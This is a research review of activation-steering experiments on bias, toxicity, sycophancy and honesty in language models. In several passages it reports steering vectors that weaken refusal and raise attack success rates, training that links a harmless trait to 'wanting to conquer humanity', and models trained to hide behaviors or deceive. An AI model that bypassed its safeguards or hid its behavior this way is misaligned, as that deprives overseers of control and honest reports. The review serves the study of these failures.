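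Reducing one demographic bias can also make others worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) targeted gender, race, religion and profession separately in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated continuations of the same sentence. A score combining fairness with coherence improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of experiments, but worsened significantly in 31.5% of the comparisons on other biases. For example, interventions against racial bias lowered the profession score by 3.2 points on average and the race score by 1.7.

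Chand and colleagues infer that models represent these categories in overlapping subspaces. But their figures combine four methods, only two of which edit activations. Both remove a direction, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. They reduced the preference for stereotypes in the category they targeted in 35% and 42.5% of runs, which is worse than chance. If removing a direction for race doesn't reliably reduce racial bias, its effect on religious bias is poor evidence that the two biases share a direction. The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, even if its biases stay the same.

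Vectors seem to carry over better when the bias stays the same and only the task changes, though this is transfer to new prompts rather than to another behavior. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), vectors for racial bias significantly reduced unfairness in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset.

None of these experiments applies a toxicity vector to sycophancy or a sycophancy vector to demographic bias. The closest evidence is Siu and colleagues' limited data on sycophancy as a side effect of steering against bias.

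### A side effect that vectors share

Vectors can share a side effect even when their target behaviors are unrelated. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, made CAA vectors for corrigibility, power seeking and self-awareness in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adding these vectors made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average success rate of attempts to bypass its safeguards rose from 9% to 27%.

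For each vector, they searched for a single direction whose removal would restore refusal while preserving the vector's intended effect and not making the model refuse harmless requests. The search largely succeeded. In the same Qwen model, the average attack success rate fell to 7.5%, and the corrected vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect.

The directions that Li and Kasneci removed for different behaviors overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Some of this similarity may come from the search itself, which used the same harmful requests and the same measure of refusal every time. To test whether the overlap was useful, they averaged the directions for the three behaviors and removed this average from a new vector, for sycophancy, in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This reduced the vector's effect on the success rate of attacks from an increase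 of 10.6 percentage points to an increase of 4.7. Removing a direction found specifically for the sycophancy vector brought the rate 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model. The damage to refusal is therefore partly shared by several vectors and partly specific to each one.

The same experiment shows that a vector's label may not describe its clearest effect. The original sycophancy vector affected refusal much more clearly than sycophancy, raising the model's sycophancy rating by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale.

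This shared side effect is weak evidence that the behaviors share a direction. If corrigibility and power seeking depended on the component that weakens refusal, removing it should have weakened both vectors, but it mostly didn't. Two vectors can still affect a third behavior in the same way, so an experimenter who measures only that behavior could easily mistake them for vectors with the same meaning. Changing refusal may also affect other behaviors, since Siu and colleagues found that weakening refusal made models more sycophantic.

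### Can hallucination and sycophancy be steered separately?

In medicine, a model that invents facts and one that gives in to a mistaken user can do similar harm. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, built separate vectors for the two failures in Gemma 3 12B and in MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model. They edited the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. They then compared the two interventions in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means greater separation:

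- whether they use different attention heads
- whether their steering vectors point in different directions
- whether the larger subspaces for the two behaviors differ
- whether steering one behavior leaves the other undisturbed

The average score was 77.30 for Gemma and 86.96 for MedGemma, and Tripathi and colleagues conclude that both models keep the behaviors clearly apart. The average overstates this separation, because three of the four scores measure where the interventions are and only the last measures what they do. Gemma scored 85.71 on heads but 50.00 on the effects of steering, while MedGemma scored 97.62 and 79.31. Steering one behavior in Gemma therefore often affected the other, as the paper acknowledges.

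One might also expect high geometry scores from unrelated interventions in a large model, because two unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular and two small selections from hundreds of attention heads usually overlap little. Without a comparison against random directions and randomly chosen heads, it is hard to tell how much separation the scores indicate.

Hallucination and sycophancy were also very similar in this experiment. In one hallucination question, the user falsely claims that a patient's record lists a different hospital service and tells the model that its answer is wrong. In the matching sycophancy question, the user makes the same false claim and tells the model to agree. The model should stick to the record in both cases, so some leakage between the vectors is unsurprising. Hallucinations that occur without prompting from a user might be easier to separate from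 sycophancy.

Vectors can fail to transfer even between kinds of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreement and praise can be controlled separately. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy are interchangeable in a Gemma model but much less so in a Llama model.

Two vectors can also interfere when an experimenter adds both at once. Zeng and colleagues combined persona vectors in pairs and found that the vectors undermined each other only when steering could substantially change both traits. Traits that the models already showed strongly without steering remained stable in combination. A test of two such traits could therefore make their vectors look independent just because neither trait had much room to change.

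### Links that training creates

If training can link behaviors, it should be possible to create such a link deliberately. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Couplings* with pairs of traits that have no natural connection. They invented three characters and had a language model write 1,000 documents about each, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and fiction. They then mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained a different model to predict the next word, as in a language model's original training. The documents described the characters but did not instruct the model to imitate them.

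After this training, the model showed almost none of the characters' traits. Further training on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of a character's two traits also brought out the other. That other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and on whether the model was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 or OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. Models that had not seen the documents learned only the trait in the questions and answers.

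The link was fairly specific to owls. One character, Acaciawl, loves owls and acacia trees. Training the Qwen model to prefer owls also made it prefer acacias. The model never preferred acacias after being trained to prefer cats, and it did so in 9% of responses after being trained to prefer eagles.

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether steering could replace the second round of training. For the Qwen model, they built a vector for one trait by computing a difference in means over responses to prompts that encouraged or discouraged it. They added the vector at one layer at a time, trying all 32 layers and a range of strengths, and asked ten questions about the other trait in each setting. The table shows the highest rate at which that other trait appeared in any setting.

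| Trait steered | Other trait | With the documents | Without the documents | With the other trait's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loving owls | Loving acacia trees | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 70% | 0% | 60% |

The percentages are rough because each setting was tested with ten responses, so a single response changes the result by 10 percentage points. They also overstate the effect of a typical setting, because each comes from the best of many settings and the other trait appeared only within limited ranges of layers and strengths. But the same kind of search never produced the other trait in the untrained model, so choosing the best setting can't explain the difference between the two models. This is strong evidence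 that the documents created the link.

The last column shows a test of whether the vectors for the two traits simply overlapped. At each layer, the experimenters removed the steering vector's component along the other trait's vector, leaving the two perpendicular. The steered trait still reached 100%, and the other trait still appeared about as often as before. Each small difference between the columns amounts to one response.

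Overlap between the two vectors therefore can't fully explain the link. Linear overlap between one behavior's vector and the other behavior's readout might, because a vector's effect on a behavior depends on that behavior's readout, which can differ from its steering vector. Suppose the vector for owls is (1, 1), the vector for acacias is (3, 1), and the readout for acacias is (0, 1). Removing the overlap between the two vectors changes the owl vector to (−0.2, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the acacia vector but still raises the acacia score by 0.6, compared with 1 before the removal.

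The character might also link the two traits. Steering toward owls could lead the model to behave like Acaciawl, and later layers could then supply Acaciawl's other preferences. The traits could then appear together in the output even if their directions were unrelated at the steered layer. Prompting gives this idea some support. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the trained model to show one trait, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, and it again never appeared in the model without the documents. A stricter test would also remove the other trait's direction from the activations at every later layer, to see where the link arises.

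The documents made the connection unusually explicit. For example, the descriptions behind the Acaciawl documents specified that anyone who doesn't prefer owls either has no particular preference among trees or prefers a tree other than the acacia. Ordinary training text rarely ties two traits together so firmly, so links that form naturally may be weaker, though they do seem to occur. Hahm and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic. Researchers would need to test a warmth vector before and after that training to find out whether it also increases sycophancy and when the link forms.

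Links of this kind don't always work in both directions, so a single test in one direction can miss them. When the experimenters trained the Qwen model on the second trait instead of the first, the first appeared in 100% of responses for the owl character and 97% for the quantum one, but never for the rubber duck. The answers discouraging friendship had an ordinary tone, so training on them may have worked against the duck's playful style.

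Links can also form in a chain. In another experiment, one set of documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. No document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, but training the model on the duck style alone led it to recommend whisky in 64% of responses. If ordinary training text creates chains like this, two behaviors could be linked even if no passage in the training data mentions both.

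## Are bias, toxicity and sycophancy each a single thing inside a model?

If "sycophancy" covers several mechanisms, a toxicity vector may affect some of them and not others. For example, it might make a model accept more false claims without increasing flattery, so the result would depend on which behavior the experimenter measured. The same is true of "toxicity" and "bias", although researchers have separated the components of sycophancy in the most detail.

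### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues compared three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement means echoing a user's false claim even though the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Genuine agreement means echoing a true claim, and sycophantic praise means exaggerated compliments. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

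The experimenters wrote arithmetic and factual questions in which they varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

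They also steered each behavior separately. In the table, the first number is the change in the steered behavior and the second is the largest change in either of the other two. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
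| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This test can't show whether the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism could produce the same apparent separation. The experimenters kept only questions that the model could answer, so before steering it agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. They then added the vector for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. If the model had just one direction, for agreeing with anything, adding it would increase agreement with false claims but could barely increase agreement with true ones, which was already near its maximum. Subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims but could barely reduce agreement with false ones, which was already near zero.

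A harder test largely avoids this problem. It uses questions in which the user suggests an answer, such as that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Before steering, the larger Qwen model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its responses, so this rate could rise or fall. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement at least 4.5 times as much as any other behavior, and the vector for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement at least 2.9 times as much. The separation was less clear in conversations where a user pressed a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine one, but both increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

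Even two distinct vectors may have parts in common. Suppose a model has one direction, a, for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction, t, for giving a correct answer. Genuine agreement would then be a + t and sycophantic agreement a − t, and their cosine similarity would be

(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

This equals 1 if t is absent and 0 if a and t are equally long. A model that doesn't work out whether an answer is correct until its middle layers would therefore show the same fall from 0.99 to 0.07, even if it had a single agreement direction throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering still worked after they removed the other behaviors' directions, but that doesn't rule out a single agreement direction, because a + t and a − t are perpendicular when a and t are equally long, so removing one leaves the other intact.

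The case for separating praise from agreement is stronger. The praise vector had no measurable effect on agreement in the harder test, and a model can compliment someone while correcting them. The main exception is Llama, where steering praise changed another behavior by almost 8 points.

Earlier researchers' success in steering "sycophancy" with one vector is no evidence that the vector controls a single mechanism. If agreement depends on the direction (1, 0) and praise on (0, 1), examples that contain both will give a vector like (1, 1), which increases both. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a more general proof by Belrose that a difference in means overlaps with every linear direction the labels could be picking out.

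### Facts and opinions

Agreement may split further into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, which Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn distinguish in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual case, the model corrects a false claim but then accepts it when the user objects. In the opinion case, it starts out neutral and then endorses the user's view.

They wrote 3,000 conversations of each type, each ending with one of ten stock objections, and had Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B reply. GPT-5 labeled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its labels. They trained probes and computed steering vectors from 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies of each type. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

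| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe, tested on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, tested on opinions / facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

Steering followed the same pattern. In Gemma, either vector worked about equally well on either type, moving the rate of sycophancy between 63% and 82%. In Llama, factual sycophancy varied by 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector, while opinion sycophancy varied by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector. So even vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.11 transferred to some extent, which is consistent with the first-order formula.

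Sycophancy may therefore be closer to one thing in Gemma than in Llama. If so, a result about sycophancy from one model may not hold in another. I'm a little cautious about this, though, because each model supplied its own replies. If the wording Llama uses to give in on facts differs from the wording it uses on opinions more than Gemma's does, Llama's vectors will also differ more, even if the underlying mechanisms don't.

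Treating the two types separately also helped in Llama. With one combined vector, Baez and colleagues could get factual sycophancy no lower than 11% and opinion sycophancy no lower than 14% without spoiling the replies. With two vectors, each at its own strength, they could reach 9% and 7%. Some of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

A vector can also reduce sycophancy without resembling the usual sycophancy vector, as the skeptical role vectors in the previous section did. Kelkar and colleagues point out that the two kinds of vector could still act through one mechanism in later layers. They also give an example in which two measures of sycophancy gave different results. When a user argued for empiricism in the persona of John Locke, unsteered Gemma flattered him and agreed. With the Skeptic vector, Gemma disagreed, but its multiple-choice answer to the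 same prompt did not change.

### Steering attention heads instead of the residual stream

A sycophancy vector may fail because it is applied to the wrong part of the model, even if the behavior is linear. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared three places to steer in two small models. They asked questions from TruthfulQA and then objected to each answer with words such as "are you sure?". Their sycophancy rate is the percentage of correct first answers that became wrong after the objection.

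They trained probes on the residual stream, on the outputs of the feedforward networks, and on individual attention heads, then steered along the directions the probes learned.

| Where they steered | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Feedforward networks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |

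In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, but steering there didn't reduce it. In Llama, steering the residual stream worked no better than a random push to the attention heads. Only steering the selected heads clearly reduced sycophancy, and mainly in Llama. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean about four fewer reversals in Gemma and more than 20 in Llama.

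The heads that best predicted sycophancy attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apology, whereas other heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering these heads interrupts information flow from the objection to the new answer. That explanation would fit a behavior that depends on reacting to someone, but it gives less reason to expect the same heads to matter for toxicity, which can appear in reply to a harmless prompt.

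They also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. Steering toward truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from giving in, while steering against sycophancy reduced the reversals. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, so moving away from sycophancy is only slightly like moving toward truthfulness.

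### Toxic directions and toxic words

Research on toxicity has focused on feedforward networks. Each network stores thousands of vectors and outputs a weighted sum of them. Some of these vectors favor swear words, so deleting them might make a model less toxic. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) deleted the 500 most toxic vectors from each of two models, GPT-2 Medium and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen.

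Deleting one toxic vector may not remove toxicity, because the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same direction. Suppose (0, 1) is the toxic direction and the network stores (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). If the first vector is deleted, the network can still produce it by subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1). Duan and colleagues found vectors that favor harmless words when their weight is positive and swear words when it is negative.

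The failure doesn't show that toxicity has several directions, although they take it as a reason to remove a whole subspace. The example above has only one toxic direction, and deleting a stored vector still doesn't remove it. Projection works because it removes the toxic component from every stored vector, turning (1, 1) into (1, 0).

Their own method, GLOSS, projects out several directions at once:

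1. At each layer, it compares the feedforward network's outputs for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds the main directions in which they differ.
2. It translates each direction into the words it favors and gives a higher score to directions with more words from a list of bad words.
3. It combines the highest-scoring directions from all layers into one subspace and removes that subspace from the networks' output weights.

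This permanently edits the weights, but it has the same effect as ablating the subspace from everything the edited networks add to the residual stream. The table shows average toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for this method, an earlier method that finds a separate subspace for each layer, and a control that removes a random subspace of the same size.

| Model | No edit | Separate subspaces | Shared subspace | Random subspace |
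|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.462 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.414 |

The random subspaces had almost no effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. The edit did make the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

More than one direction seems to matter for toxicity. The stronger evidence is that toxicity in Qwen 3 14B fell further as the experimenters removed more dimensions. Toxic directions from neighboring middle layers were also nearly identical, while those from other layers were less similar. This is weak evidence because the directions from some early and late layers seem to be mostly noise. For example, the main direction in the last layer of a smaller relative of Qwen 3 8B favored words like "Conference" and "Broadcasting".

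Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, also removed a subspace, but from the activations while the model was running. They collected toxic continuations of 2,000 prompts and deleted one word at a time to see which deletions lowered the toxicity score. For each toxic token they found, they calculated how the final activation would have to change to make that token more likely. They then took the k main directions among these changes and subtracted the activation's component in the subspace:

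h′ = h − βPh

P projects onto the toxic subspace, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With k = 1 and β = 1, this is ordinary directional ablation. It reduced toxicity by 38% in Mistral 7B and by 34% in a further-trained version.

We should expect this procedure to find several directions even if the model has only one concept of toxicity. At the last layer, the change that makes a word more likely points toward that word's unembedding vector and away from the average of the others. Different swear words have different unembedding vectors, so the subspace partly reflects how many toxic words there are. GLOSS has a similar bias because it keeps directions that favor words on a list.

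Both methods may therefore be finding a model's offensive vocabulary, which is only part of toxicity. The statements in ToxiGen are hostile to minorities but contain almost no slurs or swearing, so removing the subspace for swear words might not affect them. An experimenter could test whether toxicity is a single thing inside a model by making separate vectors for insults, threats and politely worded contempt, then checking whether each one also affects the other two.

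### Does reducing one demographic bias reduce the others?

Most steering research on bias gives each category its own vector. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight vectors for Mistral 7B, covering categories such as age, race and religion, each from 300 BBQ contrast pairs. The vectors raised accuracy on BBQ by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to be fair and 6.2% for further training on the same data. They also improved results by 8.3% on a second bias test, but by only 1% on StereoSet. This is good evidence that the method transfers between categories, but it doesn't show whether one vector could have replaced all eight.

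In one question, the police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to say who was driving. Steering changed the answer from David Li to "Can't answer". A vector for any category might have had that effect if it made the model more willing to choose "Can't answer".

Studying individual neurons is a more direct way to look for sharing. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, asked three models to fill in blanks such as "___ are always too sensitive about things." For each neuron in the feedforward networks, they estimated how much its activation added to the gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer ("Women") and the alternative ("Men"). They did this for seven categories in four languages.

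Silencing the neurons with the largest contributions lowered the BBQ bias score from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo 3 7B. The category whose top 500 neurons overlapped most with those of the other categories was gender, nationality or social class, depending on the model.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only about half a neuron on average. But every prompt asks for one word naming a social group, so some of the common neurons may simply help the model produce such a word. Most of the neurons were in the deepest layers, close to the output, which fits this explanation. Fill-in-the-blank questions about social groups that involve no stereotypes would be a useful control.

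*Fairness Pruning* (2026) found a similar concentration in three smaller models. In the most extreme model, the last layer contained between 79% and 94% of the 200 most biased neurons in each category. The categories that shared the most neurons varied with the language. In English, physical appearance tended to overlap most with religion or age, while in Spanish the largest overlap was usually between race and religion. If prejudice had one general mechanism, the pattern might be more stable. The difference could come from the training text in each language or from the wording of the test questions.

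Interventions give conflicting results:

- *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that reducing gender and racial bias in small BERT-type models also changed the scores for nationality, religion, social class and physical appearance.
- *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training larger models against gender bias improved results overall but made other biases worse on questions without enough evidence to answer. Physical appearance was affected in every model, and sexual orientation and disability also got worse.
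- Chand and colleagues, whose results the previous section described, found that interventions against one bias often worsened others.

The first result is the most favorable to a shared mechanism, but the measure makes it hard to interpret. The test compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions, and the ideal score is 50, meaning no preference. A model that chose at random would also score 50, so any change that made the model worse at distinguishing sentences would look like an improvement in every category. This can't fully explain the result, because one model went from 58.16 to 46.22, past 50 to a preference for the less stereotyped sentences.

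For their two methods that edit activations, Chand and colleagues found the direction for gender from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", which differ in gender, not gender bias. Removing that direction might make the model less able to tell whom a sentence is about without changing what it associates with women or men. Religious bias showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when they targeted another category. They suggest that religion is closely entangled with the other categories, but they also point out that the test has few questions about religion. It has 78, compared with 976 about race, so a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points.

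Even racial bias may have more than one part. A model can treat people differently because of their stated race, or because of other details that correlate with race. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* measured these two effects separately. Its race vectors from one prediction task also reduced bias on another, but mainly by reducing the direct effect of stated race. A bank that used such a vector could therefore still have a model that penalizes applicants for their neighborhood, even if it no longer penalizes them for their stated race.

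Stereotyping and open hostility may also be separate. I don't know of any experiment that builds a vector for each and tests whether it works on the other.

The closest evidence comes from Siu and colleagues, who found that reducing a Qwen model's stereotyped answers on BBQ could increase its agreement with hostile statements from ToxiGen.

### One honesty vector in four settings

Honesty seems closer to being a single thing inside a model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made a single honesty vector for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on kinds of dishonesty that were not used to make it.

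The vector came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw while reviewing code, and the affected user asked about it. Two versions of the instructions differed only at the end, where one told the model to report truthfully and the other to deflect. The experimenters trained a classifier to separate the activations for honest and dishonest responses, and used the direction it learned, which was close to the difference between the two sets' mean activations.

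They applied the vector in two ways, both of which change only activations on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moves these activations to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects them across the boundary, so those closer to it move less.

| Setting | Measure | Without the vector | Target / reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to lie about known facts (MASK) | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% / 75.5% |
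| A game in which impostors deceive their crewmates (Among Us) | Games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% / 80% |
| Models trained to hide a behavior (AuditBench) | Hidden behaviors discovered | About 40%, using the benchmark's own honesty tool | About 80–90% |
| A model made broadly misaligned by training on risky financial data | Honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% / 74.6% |

The improvements on MASK and Among Us also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, using its own vector. In the last two settings, the experimenters applied the original Llama's vector to versions of the model that had been trained further, so the direction still worked after the weights changed. With the vector, the misaligned model became more honest than the original Llama, which scored 56.3%.

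The game result is the least certain of the four. Only the impostors received the vector, so the crewmates could have won more often because the impostors played worse, even if they were no more honest. The target method did reduce Llama's general abilities. But the reflection method preserved them much better and still raised the crewmates' share of wins from 49% to 80%, so worse play probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

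### Why might some behaviors hold together?

The four honesty settings differ in why the model would deceive someone: it might be following instructions, trying to win or acting on its training. In all four it does much the same thing, withholding or contradicting something it has the information to report. With sycophancy, the reason stays roughly the same (pleasing the user), but the action varies from accepting a false claim to endorsing an opinion or paying a compliment. Perhaps a vector transfers when different situations require the same internal step, not merely when people would describe the motive in the same way.

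This would also explain some of the confusion about bias, because experimenters use the term "bias vector" for two different kinds of vector. Suppose a model answers a question about a person in two steps, first selecting the person's group as a basis for the answer and then retrieving an association with that group. A vector that acts on the first step should reduce many biases at once, but one that acts on the second, for example by weakening the link between women and nursing, should have little effect on stereotypes about age.

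However, the comparison with honesty isn't quite fair, because the studies tested different things. Herbster and colleagues tested whether one vector works in many settings, while Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether several behaviors can change separately. Both results can hold for the same behavior. If lying outright depended on (1, 0) and leaving things out depended on (0, 1), the vector (1, 1) would reduce both, and honesty would look like a single thing until someone tried to change lying and omission separately.

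The definition of a behavior also can't settle whether it is a single thing inside a model, because factual and opinion sycophancy each have the same definition in Gemma and Llama but seem much closer together in Gemma. Training presumably matters too. A model that has learned to give in to any objection might need only one direction for both, whereas a model that has learned to defend facts but be flexible about opinions would benefit from separate directions.

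Testing the honesty vector on different kinds of sycophancy would connect the two lines of research. A model that endorses a claim it knows is false is being dishonest as well as sycophantic, but it can endorse an opinion or overdo a compliment without being dishonest. If the internal step is what matters, the honesty vector should reduce sycophantic agreement about facts and have much less effect on opinions and praise. Herbster and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviors they have not yet tested.

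## Could common success come from the benchmarks?

If an honesty vector works in four very different settings, a quirk of one test probably doesn't explain its success. The evidence on bias, toxicity and sycophancy is weaker on this point, because most of it comes from short automatic tests that a model can pass without improving. The model might disagree more often, decline to answer, or write text too bland or incoherent to be offensive. The table lists each of these shortcuts with a control that exposes it.

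| Test | Shortcut | Control |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ questions without evidence | Answer "unknown" more often | Count "unknown" answers to questions with evidence |
| Agreement with mistaken users | Disagree with everyone | Measure agreement with users who are right |
| Agreement with ToxiGen's toxic statements | Disagree with everything | Add benign statements |
| Toxicity classifiers | Write bland or broken text | Measure fluency and relevance, and reverse the vector |
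| Any multiple-choice test | Favor one answer letter | Swap the letters |

The preference for a letter is a known problem. Tan and colleagues found it even with balanced examples.

### Answering "unknown" on BBQ

For BBQ questions without evidence, the error rate in the bias score is just the share of questions for which the model picks a group:

score = (share answered with a group) × (lean among those answers)

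Suppose a model has a lean of 0.5 and picks a group in 40 of 100 questions, which gives a score of 0.2. If steering makes it pick a group in only 20, the score falls to 0.1 even though its lean hasn't changed. Questions with evidence can reveal this, because "unknown" is always wrong there and their bias score excludes "unknown" answers.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports this control on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, computed a difference in means between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers and subtracted eight times each activation's component along that difference, whereas ordinary ablation subtracts the component once. The score for questions without evidence fell in all 11 categories, by an average of 0.143. The score for questions with evidence fell in only eight, by an average of 0.020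 over all 11. In four of those eight, it moved further below zero, toward a bias in the opposite direction.

The table shows five categories before and after steering. The lean is the first score divided by the share answered.

| Category | Score without evidence | Share answered with a group | Lean | Score with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.46 → 0.09 | 0.066 → −0.005 |
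| Social class | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.89 → 0.54 | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.98 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Race | 0.076 → 0.017 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.02 | −0.023 → −0.051 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

For religion, the published score improved slightly even though the lean got worse, because the model answered much less often. In a separate test of six categories, steering changed the answer to "unknown" for 23.1% of questions without evidence and 20.8% of those with it, so it made the model abstain almost regardless of whether there was evidence. On religion questions with evidence, the model's accuracy fell from 48% to 8%.

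But abstention is only part of the explanation. If every category had kept its original lean, the drop in answering alone would have produced about 30% of the average fall in the score for questions without evidence. Li and colleagues give abstention a larger role, but they mainly analyze the share of all responses that match the stereotype, which falls when a model answers less even if it has no lean. When they left out the "unknown" option, steering still made stereotyped answers less common in nine of the 11 categories.

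Some of the change in lean may come from damage to the model, since a model that chose between the groups at random would have a lean of zero. At this strength, accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.55 to 0.43 in one comparison and to 0.32 in another.

This experiment was deliberately severe. Across 99 combinations of model and settings, abstention explained more than half of the change in only 17%, and the median share it explained was 4%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 hardly abstained more in most categories, and its lean on questions with evidence fell in all six categories tested. The same method can therefore mostly change abstention in one model and preference in another, and only the rate of "unknown" answers shows which happened.

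A random vector is a poor control for this shortcut because it can't show which behavior the learned direction affects. On the age questions, a random direction of the same length changed nothing, while the learned direction mainly affected whether the model answered, rather than which group it chose. The learned direction's average cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the choice between groups was −0.016, no more than one would expect between two random directions in a model of this width. When Li and colleagues instead built a direction from the gradients of the answer options, the rate of "unknown" answers hardly changed and the lean fell four times as much, though both changes in lean were small.

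Better comparisons use methods that produce abstention directly. Instructing the Qwen model to abstain when unsure, without steering, raised its "unknown" answers on age questions from 2.1% to 23.4% of responses and reduced its stereotyped answers from 52% to 32%. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses an even simpler baseline that adds a constant to the abstention option's logit. Large constants gave nearly perfect scores on unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on answerable ones. A bias vector's score should count as evidence of less prejudice only if it beats both baselines.

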